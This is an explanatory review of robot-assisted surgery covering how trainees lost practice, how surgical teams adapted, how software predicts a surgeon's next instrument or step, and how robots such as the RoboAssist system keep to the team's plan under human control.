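### Why trainees lost practice

Trainees in open surgery learn partly by assisting. The surgeon needs someone to hold tissue and can hand over more of the operation as the trainee improves. With the da Vinci robot, the surgeon does much of the assistant's work from the console and needs less help.

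In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2018) compared how people learned robotic and traditional surgery at five sites over two years, and interviewed people at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees learned successfully by gradually taking on more of the work. In robotic surgery, they had a much smaller part in the operation, so this approved way of learning failed.

Beane's Robohub article, *Beyond safety*, describes almost a thousand hours of observation and attributes trainees' loss of practice mainly to the robot letting one surgeon do most of each procedure. In an account from UC Santa Barbara, Beane estimates that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice". The same account reports more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in the United States in 2017, 73% more than in 2012.

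Beane studied only da Vinci, and mainly in urology, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. Urology had used the robot the most and the longest, so the problem was probably not just that hospitals were still getting used to a new machine. Surgeons' choices were also part of the cause, because they could still let trainees operate but no longer had to.

Many teaching hospitals have since bought a second console. The trainer and trainee see the same picture, can pass control of the instruments back and forth, and can use an on-screen pointer. Clanahan and Awad credit this arrangement with letting trainees take on more of an operation safely. But usually only one person has control at a time, whereas in open surgery the two would hold and cut the same tissue together, so the second console only partly restores the old way of learning.

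Trainers have also had to change how they teach. A study reviewed by Nyein and colleagues identified four kinds of teaching that were both common in robotic surgery and particular to it: giving verbal directions, explaining the reasons for a decision, offering encouragement, and getting the trainee to look up from the console and talk face to face. In another study, trainers and trainees discussed their goals before the operation and reviewed it afterwards. Trainers then rated the trainees' technical skills more highly, though their ratings may have reflected the extra attention.

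The bedside role has suffered too. Wong and Crowe note that the assistant is often the least experienced or least regular member of the team, and so may be reluctant to speak up. An experienced scrub nurse may have to train the assistant during the operation. With less to do, people at the bedside can also lose concentration, even though the surgeon relies on them to notice a clash or a fault. An autonomous surgical assistant could make both problems worse by taking over more of the tasks that keep people practised and alert.

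### How teams adapted

The simplest changes are in how people speak, such as using closed-loop communication. Wong and Crowe recommend giving directions by referring to the patient's anatomy or objects in the room, because "left" can mean different things to a surgeon at the console and an assistant at the table. They report that surgeons made complete requests only 47% of the time, and that the team acted significantly faster on complete requests.

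For example, a surgeon at the console might say, "Suction," and wait. A complete request would be, "Maria, please put the suction just below the gallbladder." Maria might reply, "Suction below the gallbladder, but the robot's arm is in my way." The surgeon then knows why the suction hasn't appeared on the screen and can move the arm.

This kind of exchange makes sense, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Clanahan and Awad point out that reading requests back had improved information transfer in other areas of health care, but that nobody had explicitly studied it in robotic surgery. Reading requests back also adds to the noise in a room where people already struggle to hear each other. Some teams have used noise-cancelling headsets, and others place the console so that the surgeon can look up and see the patient and the assistant. Some newer robots have an open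 console, which lets the surgeon sit closer to the bedside.

Dedicated robotic teams are another common solution. In the English interviews, staff said that working in a regular team and training together made it easier to speak up. One nurse felt that going away to train with the surgeons "levels the hierarchy", which made it easier to ask them to slow down. Wong and Crowe cite research in which teams whose members knew each other better had fewer disruptions because they anticipated and prepared more. This fits Sexton and colleagues' findings on anticipation.

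Training for the whole team can cover skills that ordinary courses leave out, such as docking the robot or removing it in an emergency. Clanahan and Awad cite a programme for gynaecology surgeons and nurses, after which docking and operations became quicker and cheaper. However, the programme ran for four years, and robotic teams get faster with experience, so the training may not explain all of the improvement. Some hospitals have tried a team competition, the "robotic-assisted surgery Olympics", to make training more engaging.

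Researchers have also developed rating scales for non-technical skills in robotic surgery. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues, 2024) found only 17 suitable studies and three scales that relied on trained raters. One of these, ICARS, covers the usual skills, such as leadership and decision-making, and also how the surgeon sets up the console and copes with stress and distractions. Its developers tested it with 73 people in a simulated operating room.

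Several studies have found that training raises scores on such scales, and some have linked better non-technical skills to fewer near misses. Mahendran and colleagues still call for more research on whether these skills make robotic surgery safer.

Hospitals could have asked staff about many of these problems before buying a robot. In *Factors supporting and constraining the implementation of robot-assisted surgery*, an interview study, none of the hospitals had involved the operating-room team in the decision to introduce one. Most staff accepted this, and some were proud to gain a new skill. But one nurse would have "loved" to be asked, and thought people who helped choose the robot would be more driven to learn about it than people who were just told to use it.

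## How can a robot work out what the surgeon will need next?

An experienced scrub nurse anticipates what the surgeon will need by knowing the operation and watching the surgeon, but a robot has to calculate it in stages. Sensors record signals, and software uses them to infer the current step of the operation (workflow recognition). The software then forecasts the next step, and the robot chooses an action, such as picking up the clip applier. A mistake at an early stage affects all the later ones.

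Researchers usually start with video from the camera inside the abdomen, because keyhole surgery produces it anyway. Software learns from recordings in which experts have labelled each stage of the operation. It uses earlier pictures as well as the current one, since pulling on the gallbladder can look the same in two different stages. For more detail, researchers label each action by its instrument, verb and target, such as "hook, dissect, gallbladder". *DARIL* (2025) tries to predict these labels for the coming seconds, using 50 recorded gallbladder removals and 100 possible combinations of instrument, verb and target.

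Other signals provide information that the camera misses. Speech is the clearest, but once a surgeon has said "clips", the robot can no longer anticipate the request. Gaze can provide an earlier signal. According to *SurgGaze* (2026), expert surgeons look at the tissue they are treating and follow their instruments with peripheral vision, while novices often switch their gaze between the two. Software trained only on experts could therefore misinterpret a trainee's gaze. Movements of the surgeon's head, arms and body can also signal a request. A teleoperated robot already measures how its instruments move, and *Predicting the Timing of Camera Movements From the Kinematics of Instruments* (2021) uses such data to forecast when the surgeon will move the camera.

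### Updating a guess as evidence arrives

Software can rarely be certain of the next step, so it makes sense to give each possible step a probability and revise it as new signals arrive. The standard formula for this is Bayes' rule:

P(step | evidence) = P(evidence | step) × P(step) / P(evidence)

P(step) is the step's probability before the new evidence, and P(evidence | step) is how likely that evidence would be if the step came next. P(evidence) is the top line summed over all possible steps. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

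Suppose the surgeon has nearly cleared the triangle and begins to withdraw the hook. From the stage of the operation alone, the software puts clipping the duct at 50%, more dissection with a cleaned hook at 40%, and clearing blood with suction at 10%. Then the picture suddenly turns red. With invented numbers, the update looks like this:

| Possible next step | Probability before | Chance of a red picture if this step is next | Product | Probability after |
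|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the duct | 50% | 2% | 0.01 | 11% |
| Dissect further | 40% | 5% | 0.02 | 22% |
| Clear blood with suction | 10% | 60% | 0.06 | 67% |

The products add up to 0.09, so this one signal raises the probability of suction to 0.06/0.09, or 67%, making it the most likely step when it had been the least likely.

Software can easily count the same evidence twice. If the surgeon withdrew the hook because of the bleeding, the withdrawal and the red in the camera image are not independent signs, and software that treats them as independent will overestimate how likely its prediction is to be right.

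Most current systems use a neural network that learns from recordings how to turn pictures into probabilities, rather than working through this formula explicitly. But designers often add knowledge of the procedure in a similar way to the formula. The Munich system in *Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments* combines the network's output with a table of the instruments surgeons normally use in each stage, so that implausible predictions get less weight.

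### When is it worth acting early?

Whether the robot should move depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on the most likely next step. Suppose, for illustration, that offering the right instrument early saves 3 seconds, and that offering the wrong one loses 9, because the robot has to withdraw it, put it down and fetch another. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, the average gain in seconds is 3p − 9(1 − p), so offering the instrument saves time on average only when p is greater than 9/(3 + 9), or 75%. With suction at 67%, offering it would lose about a second on average.

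The robot could instead get the suction ready out of the surgeon's way. If that also saves 3 seconds when the prediction is right but loses only 1 second when it is wrong, the threshold falls to 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. With a 67% chance of being right, preparing the suction saves about 1.7 seconds on average. The same prediction justifies preparing the instrument but not offering it. Scrub nurses make a similar compromise when they hold an instrument ready without offering it.

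The rule works only if the probabilities are realistic. When software gives a probability of 90%, it should be right about nine times in ten. If it is right only six times in ten, a robot that relied on the 90% figure would offer the instrument and lose 1.8 seconds on average.

Waiting for another second of video usually improves the prediction but leaves the robot less time to move. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off in warning systems, where an earlier warning gives the team more time to respond but relies on more ambiguous cues.

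Harm to a patient cannot be measured in seconds. If designers counted a bile duct injury as 100,000 lost seconds, enough slightly quicker operations would justify one injury under the formula, although the injured patient gains nothing from the time saved. A few dozen recordings also cannot establish how often a rare injury would happen. The threshold is therefore useful only for choosing among actions that are harmless when wrong. A robot could reasonably lay out the clip applier on a 30% chance that the surgeon will need it next, but it should not let go of the liver on an estimated 76% chance that the surgeon has finished.

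### From gestures to anticipation

Early robotic scrub nurses waited for a request. *Humanoid robots in the operating room* describes Penelope, which used speech recognition and machine vision to hand over and take back instruments, and Quirubot, which identified instruments with a camera. *RoboNurse-VLA* (2024) lists among its predecessors a gesture-driven scrub robot from 2011 and one that used eye tracking. Such a robot can start moving only after it has recognised the request. Because robots deliver instruments more slowly than people do, the surgeon has to wait.

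Zhou and Wachs (2017), in *Early Prediction for Physical Human Robot Collaboration in the Operating Room*, tried to save some of this time by predicting when the surgeon would request an instrument, though not which one. This is called turn-taking prediction, because a request hands the next turn to the nurse.

Twelve engineering students played the surgeon in a mock operation, opening and closing the abdomen of a patient simulator five times each. An armband, a headset and a motion-sensing camera recorded arm and head movements, posture, muscle and brain signals and sound 20 times a second. The researchers used video to mark 846 requests, each running from the first cue, such as a shift in posture, to the last, such as a hand gesture. A typical request lasted about two seconds. Head movement, sound and arm movement were the most useful signals.

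Zhou and Wachs then compared the software with people who watched the same recordings and judged whether the surgeon wanted an instrument. The software did better during the first 30% of a request, so it could give a useful prediction about 1.4 seconds before the request was complete. After that, people did better by about 6%.

This head start is real but small, and the test made it easier to achieve. The researchers had already cut the recordings into short segments, each showing either a request or ordinary work, so the result does not show how many false alarms the software would raise over a whole operation. They also assumed that a surgeon who begins a request never changes their mind, which human nurses cannot assume.

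The Munich system from 2024 predicts the next instrument itself. Its developers used 12 of 62 recorded gallbladder removals to teach the software to recognise the shapes of instruments and organs. They used 34 of the other 50 for training, eight for adjusting the software and eight for the final test. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the right instrument between six seconds before the old one disappeared from the picture and one second after.

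The paper presents its main result, 71.5%, as the share of instruments the software anticipated. It is actually an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, the share of predictions that were right, was 77%, and recall, the share of actual changes that the software caught, was 70%. The average also covers very different results for different instruments:

| Instrument | F1 score | What makes it easy or hard to predict |
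|---|---|---|
| Grasper in the left port | 96% | Surgeons mostly change it when one stage gives way to another |
| Clip applier | 76% | Its timing depends partly on the surgeon |
| Retrieval bag | 54% | Surgeons pack the gallbladder at different moments |
| Scissors | 34% | The number of clips placed first varies with the surgeon and the anatomy |
| Irrigator in the right port | 17% | Surgeons asked for it only three times in the eight test operations |

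The best results were for instrument changes in the left port, which surgeons made about four times per operation, compared with about 20 times in the right port. The robot would therefore be less reliable for the changes surgeons make more often.

### What newer systems can predict

Results from 2025 and 2026 go beyond the Munich system in several ways, but they come from different tests, so none can be compared directly with the 71.5%.

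Software can now recognise the current stage of a gallbladder removal well. Most researchers test this on Cholec80, a public set of 80 videos divided into seven stages. *CoStoDet-DDPM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) labelled an average of 94.5% of the video frames correctly. *SurgicalMamba* (2026) did better on every measure than the earlier methods it was compared with.

General-purpose AI models have done much worse than specialised software. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on several kinds of surgery. The best identified 24.8% of stages correctly, which is less than the 29.9% it would have scored by always guessing the most common stage. But the commercial models tested were small or fairly old, and the models had to judge from selected pictures. In *Surg-R1* (2026), the larger Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about 52% on Cholec80, compared with 80.9%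 for a model built for surgery. Neither paper tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Forecasting the next event is harder. Yang and colleagues also trained their software to estimate how many minutes remain until each instrument appears, up to a limit of two or five minutes. With the two-minute limit, its estimates were off by an average of 56 seconds when the instrument was due within 12 seconds. With the five-minute limit, they were off by an average of 1 minute 46 seconds when it was due within 30 seconds. This still improved on a method based on work from 2017, which was off by more than three and a half minutes in the five-minute test. But an error of nearly a minute is far too large for timing a handover, so estimates like these could at most help a circulating nurse decide when to fetch something.

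*SWAG*, also from 2025, generates a sequence of future stages, while earlier methods forecast only one future event of each kind. This difference matters when the surgeon will need the same instrument twice.

Predicting where the surgeon will work has been more successful. In *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their software by finding where instruments touched the tissue in a recording, then following that patch through the other frames as it stretched and moved. The software could learn from this where a surgeon was about to act, without experts having to mark every frame.

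In 13 gallbladder removals, Gu and colleagues tracked the eyes of both the surgeon and the assistant holding the camera. The assistant's gaze typically followed the surgeon's by about 0.2 seconds, while the spot predicted by the software moved at almost the same time as the surgeon's gaze. The predicted spot was also closer than the assistant's gaze to where the surgeon was looking. But it did not consistently move ahead of the surgeon's gaze, so the software anticipated the surgeon's hand movements more than where the surgeon would look.

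The researchers then used the software in live surgery, where it enlarged the part of the picture around the predicted spot and showed the result on a second monitor, next to the ordinary view. They compared 12 operations with this display to 12 similar ones without it. With the display, surgeons gave the assistant about three fewer spoken instructions while clearing the triangle, and about two fewer while separating the gallbladder from the liver. The surgeons also reported a lower workload.

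The study was small, the camera assistants were all novices, and three of the authors work for a surgical company. The surgeons could also see which condition they were in, which may have affected their ratings. Still, it is one of the few tests of anticipation during real operations. The way the software acts probably helped, because if a prediction is wrong, the surgeon can look at the other monitor. This lets the software act on fairly uncertain predictions. A robot that moved the actual camera would need to be more certain, because a mistake could take away the surgeon's only view.

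### Why high accuracy can hide bad timing

Software that labels the stage of an operation second by second can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong at every change of stage, which is often when the surgeon needs a different instrument. In a 30-minute gallbladder removal, software with 95% accuracy mislabels 90 of the 1,800 seconds. If the operation has seven stages in a row, those 90 seconds could be a 15-second error at each of the six changes between them.

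In *TTDF*, Guo, Valdastri and Sarikaya (2026) ran a typical stage-recognition program on 40 Cholec80 videos and treated every change in its output as an announcement that a new stage had begun. Because the output flickered between stages, there were 6.6 false announcements for every real change, and only 9% of the announcements were correct.

Guo and colleagues then filtered the output. They accepted a new stage only if it lasted five seconds and followed an order that had occurred in the training videos. A second program checked whether the picture and the probabilities had changed.

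| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct announcements | 9% | 47% |
| Real changes detected | 67% | 53% |
| False announcements per real change | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| Typical delay | None | 6 seconds |

The filter removed most of the false alarms, but the software now missed nearly half of the real changes and detected the rest about six seconds late, a delay longer than the three seconds saved by acting early in the earlier example. Because the filter requires a familiar order of stages, it will also reject an unusual sequence even when the surgeon really has gone back to an earlier stage.

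*SurgStream* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge and timing in one system. The software answers questions about a gallbladder removal as the video plays and issues alerts without being asked. During training, each alert had an earliest useful moment and a deadline rather than a single correct time. In the test, a reminder to prepare for the next stage had to come in the 60 seconds before that stage began, and an alert about a change of stage had to come within ten seconds after the change.

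The software answered 84% of questions about the current scene correctly, but its F1 score for correct and well-timed alerts was only 17%. Even with a full minute to give a reminder, it usually failed to give the right one in that time. Prompting it every five seconds raised the F1 score to 21%, and another model prompted the same way reached 24%. As of November 2026, the gap between recognising a step and choosing when to act was still very wide.

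### Rare events, personal habits and missing recordings

Software has the fewest examples of the events in which a team most needs help. If surgeons asked for the irrigator in the right port as often in the Munich training videos as in the test videos, the software had only about 13 examples of that request. Software can also wrongly predict a common instrument. Most gallbladder removals involve an irrigator at some point, and the software built by Yang, Li and colleagues predicted one in an operation where the surgeon never used it. They suggest that whether a surgeon uses an irrigator depends on the surgeon and the patient, and that there were too few videos for the software to learn how.

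Software could partly make up for this by offering a shortlist of likely actions. *A surgical activity model of laparoscopic cholecystectomy for co-operation with collaborative robots* reports a mean average precision of only 25.7% for recognising detailed actions (a measure of how well the software ranks the possible actions), but the right action was among the five most likely ones 85.3% of the time. A robot could use such a list to keep several instruments within reach while waiting for a clearer signal.

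Surgeons' habits also vary, so what the software learns from some surgeons may not apply to others. The Munich system predicted drains fairly well, with an F1 score of 77%, but only because surgeons at that hospital routinely place one at the end of the operation. In a hospital without this routine, the robot would keep preparing unwanted drains.

The review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) finds that methods for adapting a robot to a surgeon's preferences often need extensive tuning for each user. It also describes a study in which less experienced surgeons benefited more from autonomous assistance than experienced ones did. A human nurse can start with a page of notes about a new surgeon and ask questions during the first operation. A robot may need something similar, such as a short list of settings the surgeon can check beforehand, because waiting for dozens of recordings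 of each surgeon would be impractical.

More data would help with both problems, but few recordings are available. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* reports that developers typically train surgical AI on only dozens of cases, and that the data recorded during operations are mainly camera views from inside the body. These views cannot show that the suction bottle is full, that the nurse is still counting sponges or that the surgeon has just warned the anaesthetist about a change of plan.

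Researchers have begun to record the whole room. *MM-OR* (2025) combines video from several angles with speech, data from a robot and labels for the next action. *EgoExOR* (2025) adds team members' first-person views, gaze and hand positions. *Event-Level Detection of Surgical Instrument Handovers in Videos with Interpretable Vision Models* (2026) detects when handovers happen in video of real operations and whether the instrument is going to the surgeon or coming back. Software like this could collect examples of handovers without anyone marking each one by hand.

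Privacy concerns limit how much hospitals are willing to record. In *Automated surgical workflow recognition in privacy-preserving depth videos of the operating room*, Gerats, Wolterink and Broeders (2025) used overhead cameras that measure distance and do not capture enough detail to identify people. This would probably also make it harder to see where someone is looking or which of two similar instruments a nurse has picked up.

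Even a complete recording shows only what people did, not what they expected. If a nurse hands over clips, the video cannot show whether the nurse was sure of the choice or was just as ready to pass the suction. A robot that learns only from the handover may copy the action without learning how sure the nurse was.

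## How can a robot and a surgical team keep to the same plan?

Even a robot that correctly predicts the surgeon's next step can get in the way. The surgeon may change the plan without the robot's software detecting it, or the scrub nurse may be unable to tell which way the robot's arm will swing. Human teams avoid many such problems because their members have a shared mental model, and some researchers want to give robots one too. Others think a surgical robot should be a good tool, and that calling it a teammate misleads the people who design and use it.

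One way to test these views is to imagine a robot that holds a retractor, an instrument that keeps tissue out of the way. In a gallbladder removal, the robot might hold the liver up for half an hour and adjust its pull as the surgeon works underneath.

### What joint work requires

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four requirements for people who coordinate their actions. They must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect each other, and maintain common ground. The agreement is usually unspoken, and it obliges anyone who is about to drop out to warn the others. Drivers, for example, have an unspoken agreement to follow the rules of the road, and one who breaks them to rush someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn the others.

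For the robot with the retractor, the four requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | What it would mean at the operating table |
|---|---|
| Agreement to work together | The arm holds until someone with authority releases it, and gives a warning if it is about to lose its grip |
| Predictability | The surgeon can count on the arm to stay still while a clip goes on |
| Directability | The surgeon can stop the arm, move it or reduce its pull at any moment |
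| Common ground | The surgeon can check whether the robot has registered a change of plan |

A metal retractor clamped to the table already does well on two of these, because it stays exactly where someone put it and anyone at the table can move it. It does this without a model of the operation, but it cannot warn anyone that the tissue is slipping.

A robotic arm that adjusts itself is more useful but harder to work with. Klein and colleagues describe a similar problem in aircraft, where automation can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The pilots may not learn of the ice until the automation is close to its limit, and then have to take over unprepared. A retractor arm that silently pulled harder as the tissue slipped could surprise a surgeon in the same way.

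Klein and colleagues warn that alarms with fixed limits tend to go off too early or too late because their limits don't change with the situation. An alarm set to a single force limit would not suit both healthy and inflamed tissue, for example, because a pull that healthy tissue tolerates could tear inflamed tissue.

They also point out that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. Suppose the arm learned over several operations that one surgeon likes a firmer pull. The surgeon might be pleased, but a first assistant who was used to the arm's old behaviour would have to learn its new behaviour. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, instead prioritise letting people see what the machine is doing and will do next, and letting them redirect it easily.

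In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make. They expected machines to join teams only as a young child or novice can, taking language too literally and missing nuance. Language models have since made machines much better at interpreting speech, but a robot that understands everything the surgeon says can still move when nobody expects it to.

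### Teammate or tool?

Supporters of robot teammates argue that robots need more than good controls. *The importance of shared mental models and shared situation awareness* calls a shared understanding of the world a core part of turning robots from tools into teammates. A 2025 survey, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues), also argues that machines must act as teammates rather than "mere tools".

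One way to build a shared mental model into a machine is to write the knowledge out as explicit statements. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, used a framework that records what each person or robot can do, what each is doing, what each activity requires, who has which role and who may give orders to whom. Rules then connect these statements. One of them reads:

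Proposes(A, B, goal) ∧ Superior(A, B) ∧ Available-For(B, goal) ⇒ Accepts(B, A, goal)

B accepts a goal from A if A outranks B and B is free to take the goal on. When a surgeon tells the retractor arm to let go, the surgeon is A and the arm is B. Engineers can read and check such a rule before an operation, which is hard to do with the inside of a neural network.

Someone would first have to specify who outranks whom, though, and surgical teams often disagree about who is responsible for tasks such as positioning the patient. The programmer would need to know, for instance, whether the anaesthetist may order the robot's arm to release the liver before the table tilts.

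Gervits and colleagues tested the framework in a virtual spacecraft. Each participant marked the positions of rocks on a map while two robots repaired damaged tubes. In half the teams, the robots shared one store of knowledge, so each had up-to-date information about the other's position and repairs. In the other half, each robot had its own store, and the participant could pass information between the robots by speaking.

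Teams whose robots shared knowledge scored about 70% higher. They repaired 54% of the damaged tubes, compared with 35% for the other teams, and marked the map more accurately. Participants did not report less workload or better situation awareness. Part of the benefit came from robots no longer going to the same place, and people rarely took the time to pass on information themselves.

The result gives limited support for robot teammates because the robots shared a model with each other, but the software had no comparable record of what the participant knew or intended. The researchers also excluded eight of the 36 participants for very low scores or short sessions, which they took as a sign of not following instructions, and two more for technical faults. Removing people because of their results can distort a comparison, especially one with only 13 people in each group. The experiment gives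 good reason to let a retractor arm and a camera arm exchange data, but it does not establish that either arm needs a model of the surgeon.

Opponents of the idea of robots as teammates start from how readily people accept it. In an experiment with 56 people, described in *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) found that participants who were told they and a computer depended on each other treated it as a member of their team. But Nass and Victoria Groom later concluded that "robots fail as teammates", as Shneiderman quotes them in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a book on human-centred AI. They reasoned that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to treat it as a human colleague, and that people react badly when it falls short.

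People may treat a machine as a teammate long before it can do a teammate's job. A surgeon who thinks of the retractor arm as a first assistant might expect it to notice bleeding at the edge of the picture, as a person would, even though the arm measures only force and position.

Shneiderman adds that computers cannot take legal or moral responsibility, and that designers who imitate people fail to use what machines do better. One team built a rescue robot that described its camera view in text messages, although the video would have given the operators more detail, faster. The retractor would repeat this mistake if it said "I'm pulling quite hard" instead of displaying the exact force on a screen, which no human assistant can provide.

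Shneiderman says da Vinci "is not a teammate" but a "tele-bot", a device under human control. That label fits da Vinci because the surgeon commands every movement, but it fits a self-adjusting retractor less well because the surgeon is doing something else while the arm moves. Shneiderman does not oppose automation, and *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, states the aim as "greater human control of ever-increasing automation". A retractor built on that principle might adjust its own pull, but only within limits the surgeon had set.

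Both sides would therefore want the surgeon to be able to see what the arm is about to do and to stop it at once. They disagree about whether the software also needs a model of the surgeon's plan, and the answer depends on what the arm does by itself. An arm that stays where the surgeon leaves it doesn't need one, and neither does an arm that keeps the tissue at constant tension, though it does need good measurements of the tissue. Only an arm that lets go or takes a new grip at the right stage needs a model of where the surgeon is in the operation and what comes next.

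The criteria Jonker and van Riemsdijk propose are a sensible way to settle such cases. They cover how much knowledge a team of people and machines should share, what it should be about, and which members should share it. For each decision the robot makes alone, designers can ask what the decision depends on and who else needs to know about it.

### How RoboAssist keeps its plan up to date

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system for a robot that has to follow the surgeon's plan. The robot, a walking humanoid called the Unitree G1, fetched gauze, syringes and instruments from a table and handed them to a person playing the surgeon in a simulated operating room. Cameras and microphones supplied the observations, and a language model planned the tasks.

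RoboAssist keeps two separate records, one of which estimates the surgeon's progress. Each entry in that record contains an action or state, such as "disinfection completed", the source of the estimate (speech, video or only the model's inference), and the evidence that would confirm the estimate.

The other record lists the robot's tasks in order. Each entry gives the skill to use, the physical conditions it needs, the expected result and the task's status (pending, under way, completed, failed or cancelled). The two records are separate because the robot can carry out its own tasks but can only estimate what the surgeon is doing.

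A gate links the robot's work to the surgeon's by making a robot task wait until the software has confirmed certain facts about the surgeon. For example, if the robot should hand over gauze only after the surgeon has finished disinfecting the skin, it must wait until the cameras provide evidence of that or the surgeon confirms it. A task that depends on several facts starts only when all of them hold. Evidence that contradicts an earlier confirmation closes the gate again.

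A prediction can never open a gate, however confident the software is. It can only start preparatory work, such as fetching the gauze, which needs no gate. This turns the scrub nurse's habit of preparing an instrument without offering it into a fixed rule. If the software predicts that the dissection is nearly over, an arm holding a retractor could get ready to move, but it would let go of the liver only when the surgeon said so.

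Suppose the surgeon has asked for gauze, a syringe and scissors, in that order. While the robot is fetching the gauze, the surgeon says, "Scissors before the syringe."

| Task | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch gauze (under way) | Kept |
| 2 | Hand over gauze, once disinfection is complete | Kept |
| 3 | Fetch syringe | Fetch scissors |
| 4 | Hand over syringe, once the surgeon is ready | Hand over scissors, once the surgeon is ready |
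| 5 | Fetch scissors | Fetch syringe |
| 6 | Hand over scissors, once the surgeon is ready | Hand over syringe, once the surgeon is ready |

The software finds the earliest unfinished task that the change affects, which here is task 3. It keeps the plan before that task and rewrites the rest. It also rechecks facts that may have changed, such as where the robot is and what it is holding. If the robot had already picked up the syringe, the software would first have interrupted that task, and the new plan would have had to deal with the syringe in the robot's hand.

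Jia and colleagues tested this with 16 trials per method and changed the order of the requests once in each trial. The simpler agent had the same cameras, memory, skills and safety systems, but no separate records or gates. Another version kept the records and gates but rewrote all unfinished tasks after a change.

| Method | Successful trials out of 16 | Average time to replan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 0 (0%) | Not applicable |
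| Simpler agent | 9 (56.25%) | 3.97 seconds |
| RoboAssist with full replanning | 11 (68.75%) | 3.62 seconds |
| RoboAssist | 13 (81.25%) | 1.20 seconds |

The gain in speed is convincing because the gap of 2.4 seconds was several times larger than the variation in replanning times between trials. RoboAssist was faster because the language model had less to rewrite; it processed 43% less text. But the times leave out speech recognition and the robot's movements, including its walk to the table and back, so the surgeon would notice a smaller relative improvement.

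The success rates are much less certain. RoboAssist succeeded in only four more trials than the simpler agent. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in four (Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from about 57% to 93% for RoboAssist and from 33% to 77% for the simpler agent. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would have required about 50 trials per method. RoboAssist and the version with full replanning differed by only two trials.

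A trial counted as successful only if the robot physically completed every delivery, so a failure does not necessarily mean the plan was bad. In a separate test of longer tasks, RoboAssist succeeded in six of seven trials and the simpler agent in five.

The gates stop the robot from acting on a guess about the future, but software still has to judge whether the evidence is there. If it mistakes a pause for the end of disinfection, the gate opens at the wrong time. These trials did not measure this weakness. The record of human progress would also need to cover more people before the system could work with a full surgical team. The robot's next task could depend on whether the anaesthetist is about to tilt the table or the scrub nurse is in the middle of a count.

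### Three layers of protection

RoboAssist does not rely on a correct plan to keep people safe. Three further layers monitor the robot as it moves:

| Layer | What it monitors | What it does | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | The distance to a protected area around the surgeon | Slows the robot as it approaches and stops it at the boundary | Not reported |
| Handover | Camera images, which an AI model checks for people who are too close or move unexpectedly | Interrupts the handover and moves away | 4.833 seconds |
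| Whole body | Unusual force, fast joint movement and persistent shaking | Stops all movement until someone outside the system restarts it | 20.11 milliseconds, for force |

The whole-body layer can override the other two. Once it stops the robot, the robot stays stopped even if the force returns to normal, so it cannot start moving again while someone is freeing a trapped hand.

The handover layer takes nearly five seconds to react, which is far too slow to prevent most collisions. A human scrub nurse standing close to the surgeon completes a whole handover in less than a second. The force sensor reacts about 240 times faster than the handover layer, but only after the robot has pushed against something, which might be the arm of a surgeon holding a scalpel.

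Jia and colleagues ran five trials with hazards that the cameras could not see. The robot responded protectively in all of them with the whole-body layer on, but in only 40% with it off. This is a good reason to have a layer that does not depend on cameras, though five trials are too few to show how often it would fail.

### How people learn what the robot will do

A robot that tracked the surgeon's progress perfectly would still be hard to work with if nobody could tell what it was about to do. People judge each other's next move partly from how they reach for things, and a robot arm's path can provide a similar cue. If the clip applier and the scissors lie side by side, the shortest paths to them look almost the same until the last moment. If the arm swings a little wide, towards the outer side of the tool it is about to take, the nurse can tell sooner which tool it will pick up. The wider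 path takes longer and needs more room, which is scarce beside an operating table.

A robot can say what it is going to do before it starts moving. In the spacecraft experiment by Gervits and colleagues, the robots announced each action when they began it and when they finished it. They also repeated instructions back, as people do in closed-loop communication. When told to move, a robot would reply, "Robot two here, okay I am moving to area Alpha." A participant who had asked for a different area could correct the mistake before the robot got there.

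Such replies were needed because the robots' software could correctly interpret and carry out only about half of the instructions. Newer language models would probably do better, but a surgeon and a robot would still need agreed words for positions and directions. A reply is the quickest way to check that the robot has interpreted "left" as the surgeon intended.

An arm that announced every small adjustment of a retractor would soon irritate the team. Klein and colleagues' ten challenges include limiting the effort coordination takes and directing people's attention without flooding them with messages. The arm could make small corrections silently, show its force on the screen, and speak only before a movement that would change what the surgeon sees or where the assistant can put a hand.

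People can also learn a robot's behaviour by training with it. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted an exercise in which human team members swap jobs. They asked 36 people to place screws in three positions for a robot to drill. Some wanted to place all the screws first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one as soon as it was placed. The researchers deliberately started the software with a plan that differed from the person's preference.

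Training took place in a virtual environment and alternated between two phases. In the first, the person placed screws and the robot drilled, while the software counted what the person did next in each situation to learn to predict them. In the second, they swapped jobs. Each time the person chose a drilling action, the software added a fixed amount to that action's value in that situation, and so learned how the person wanted the drilling done.

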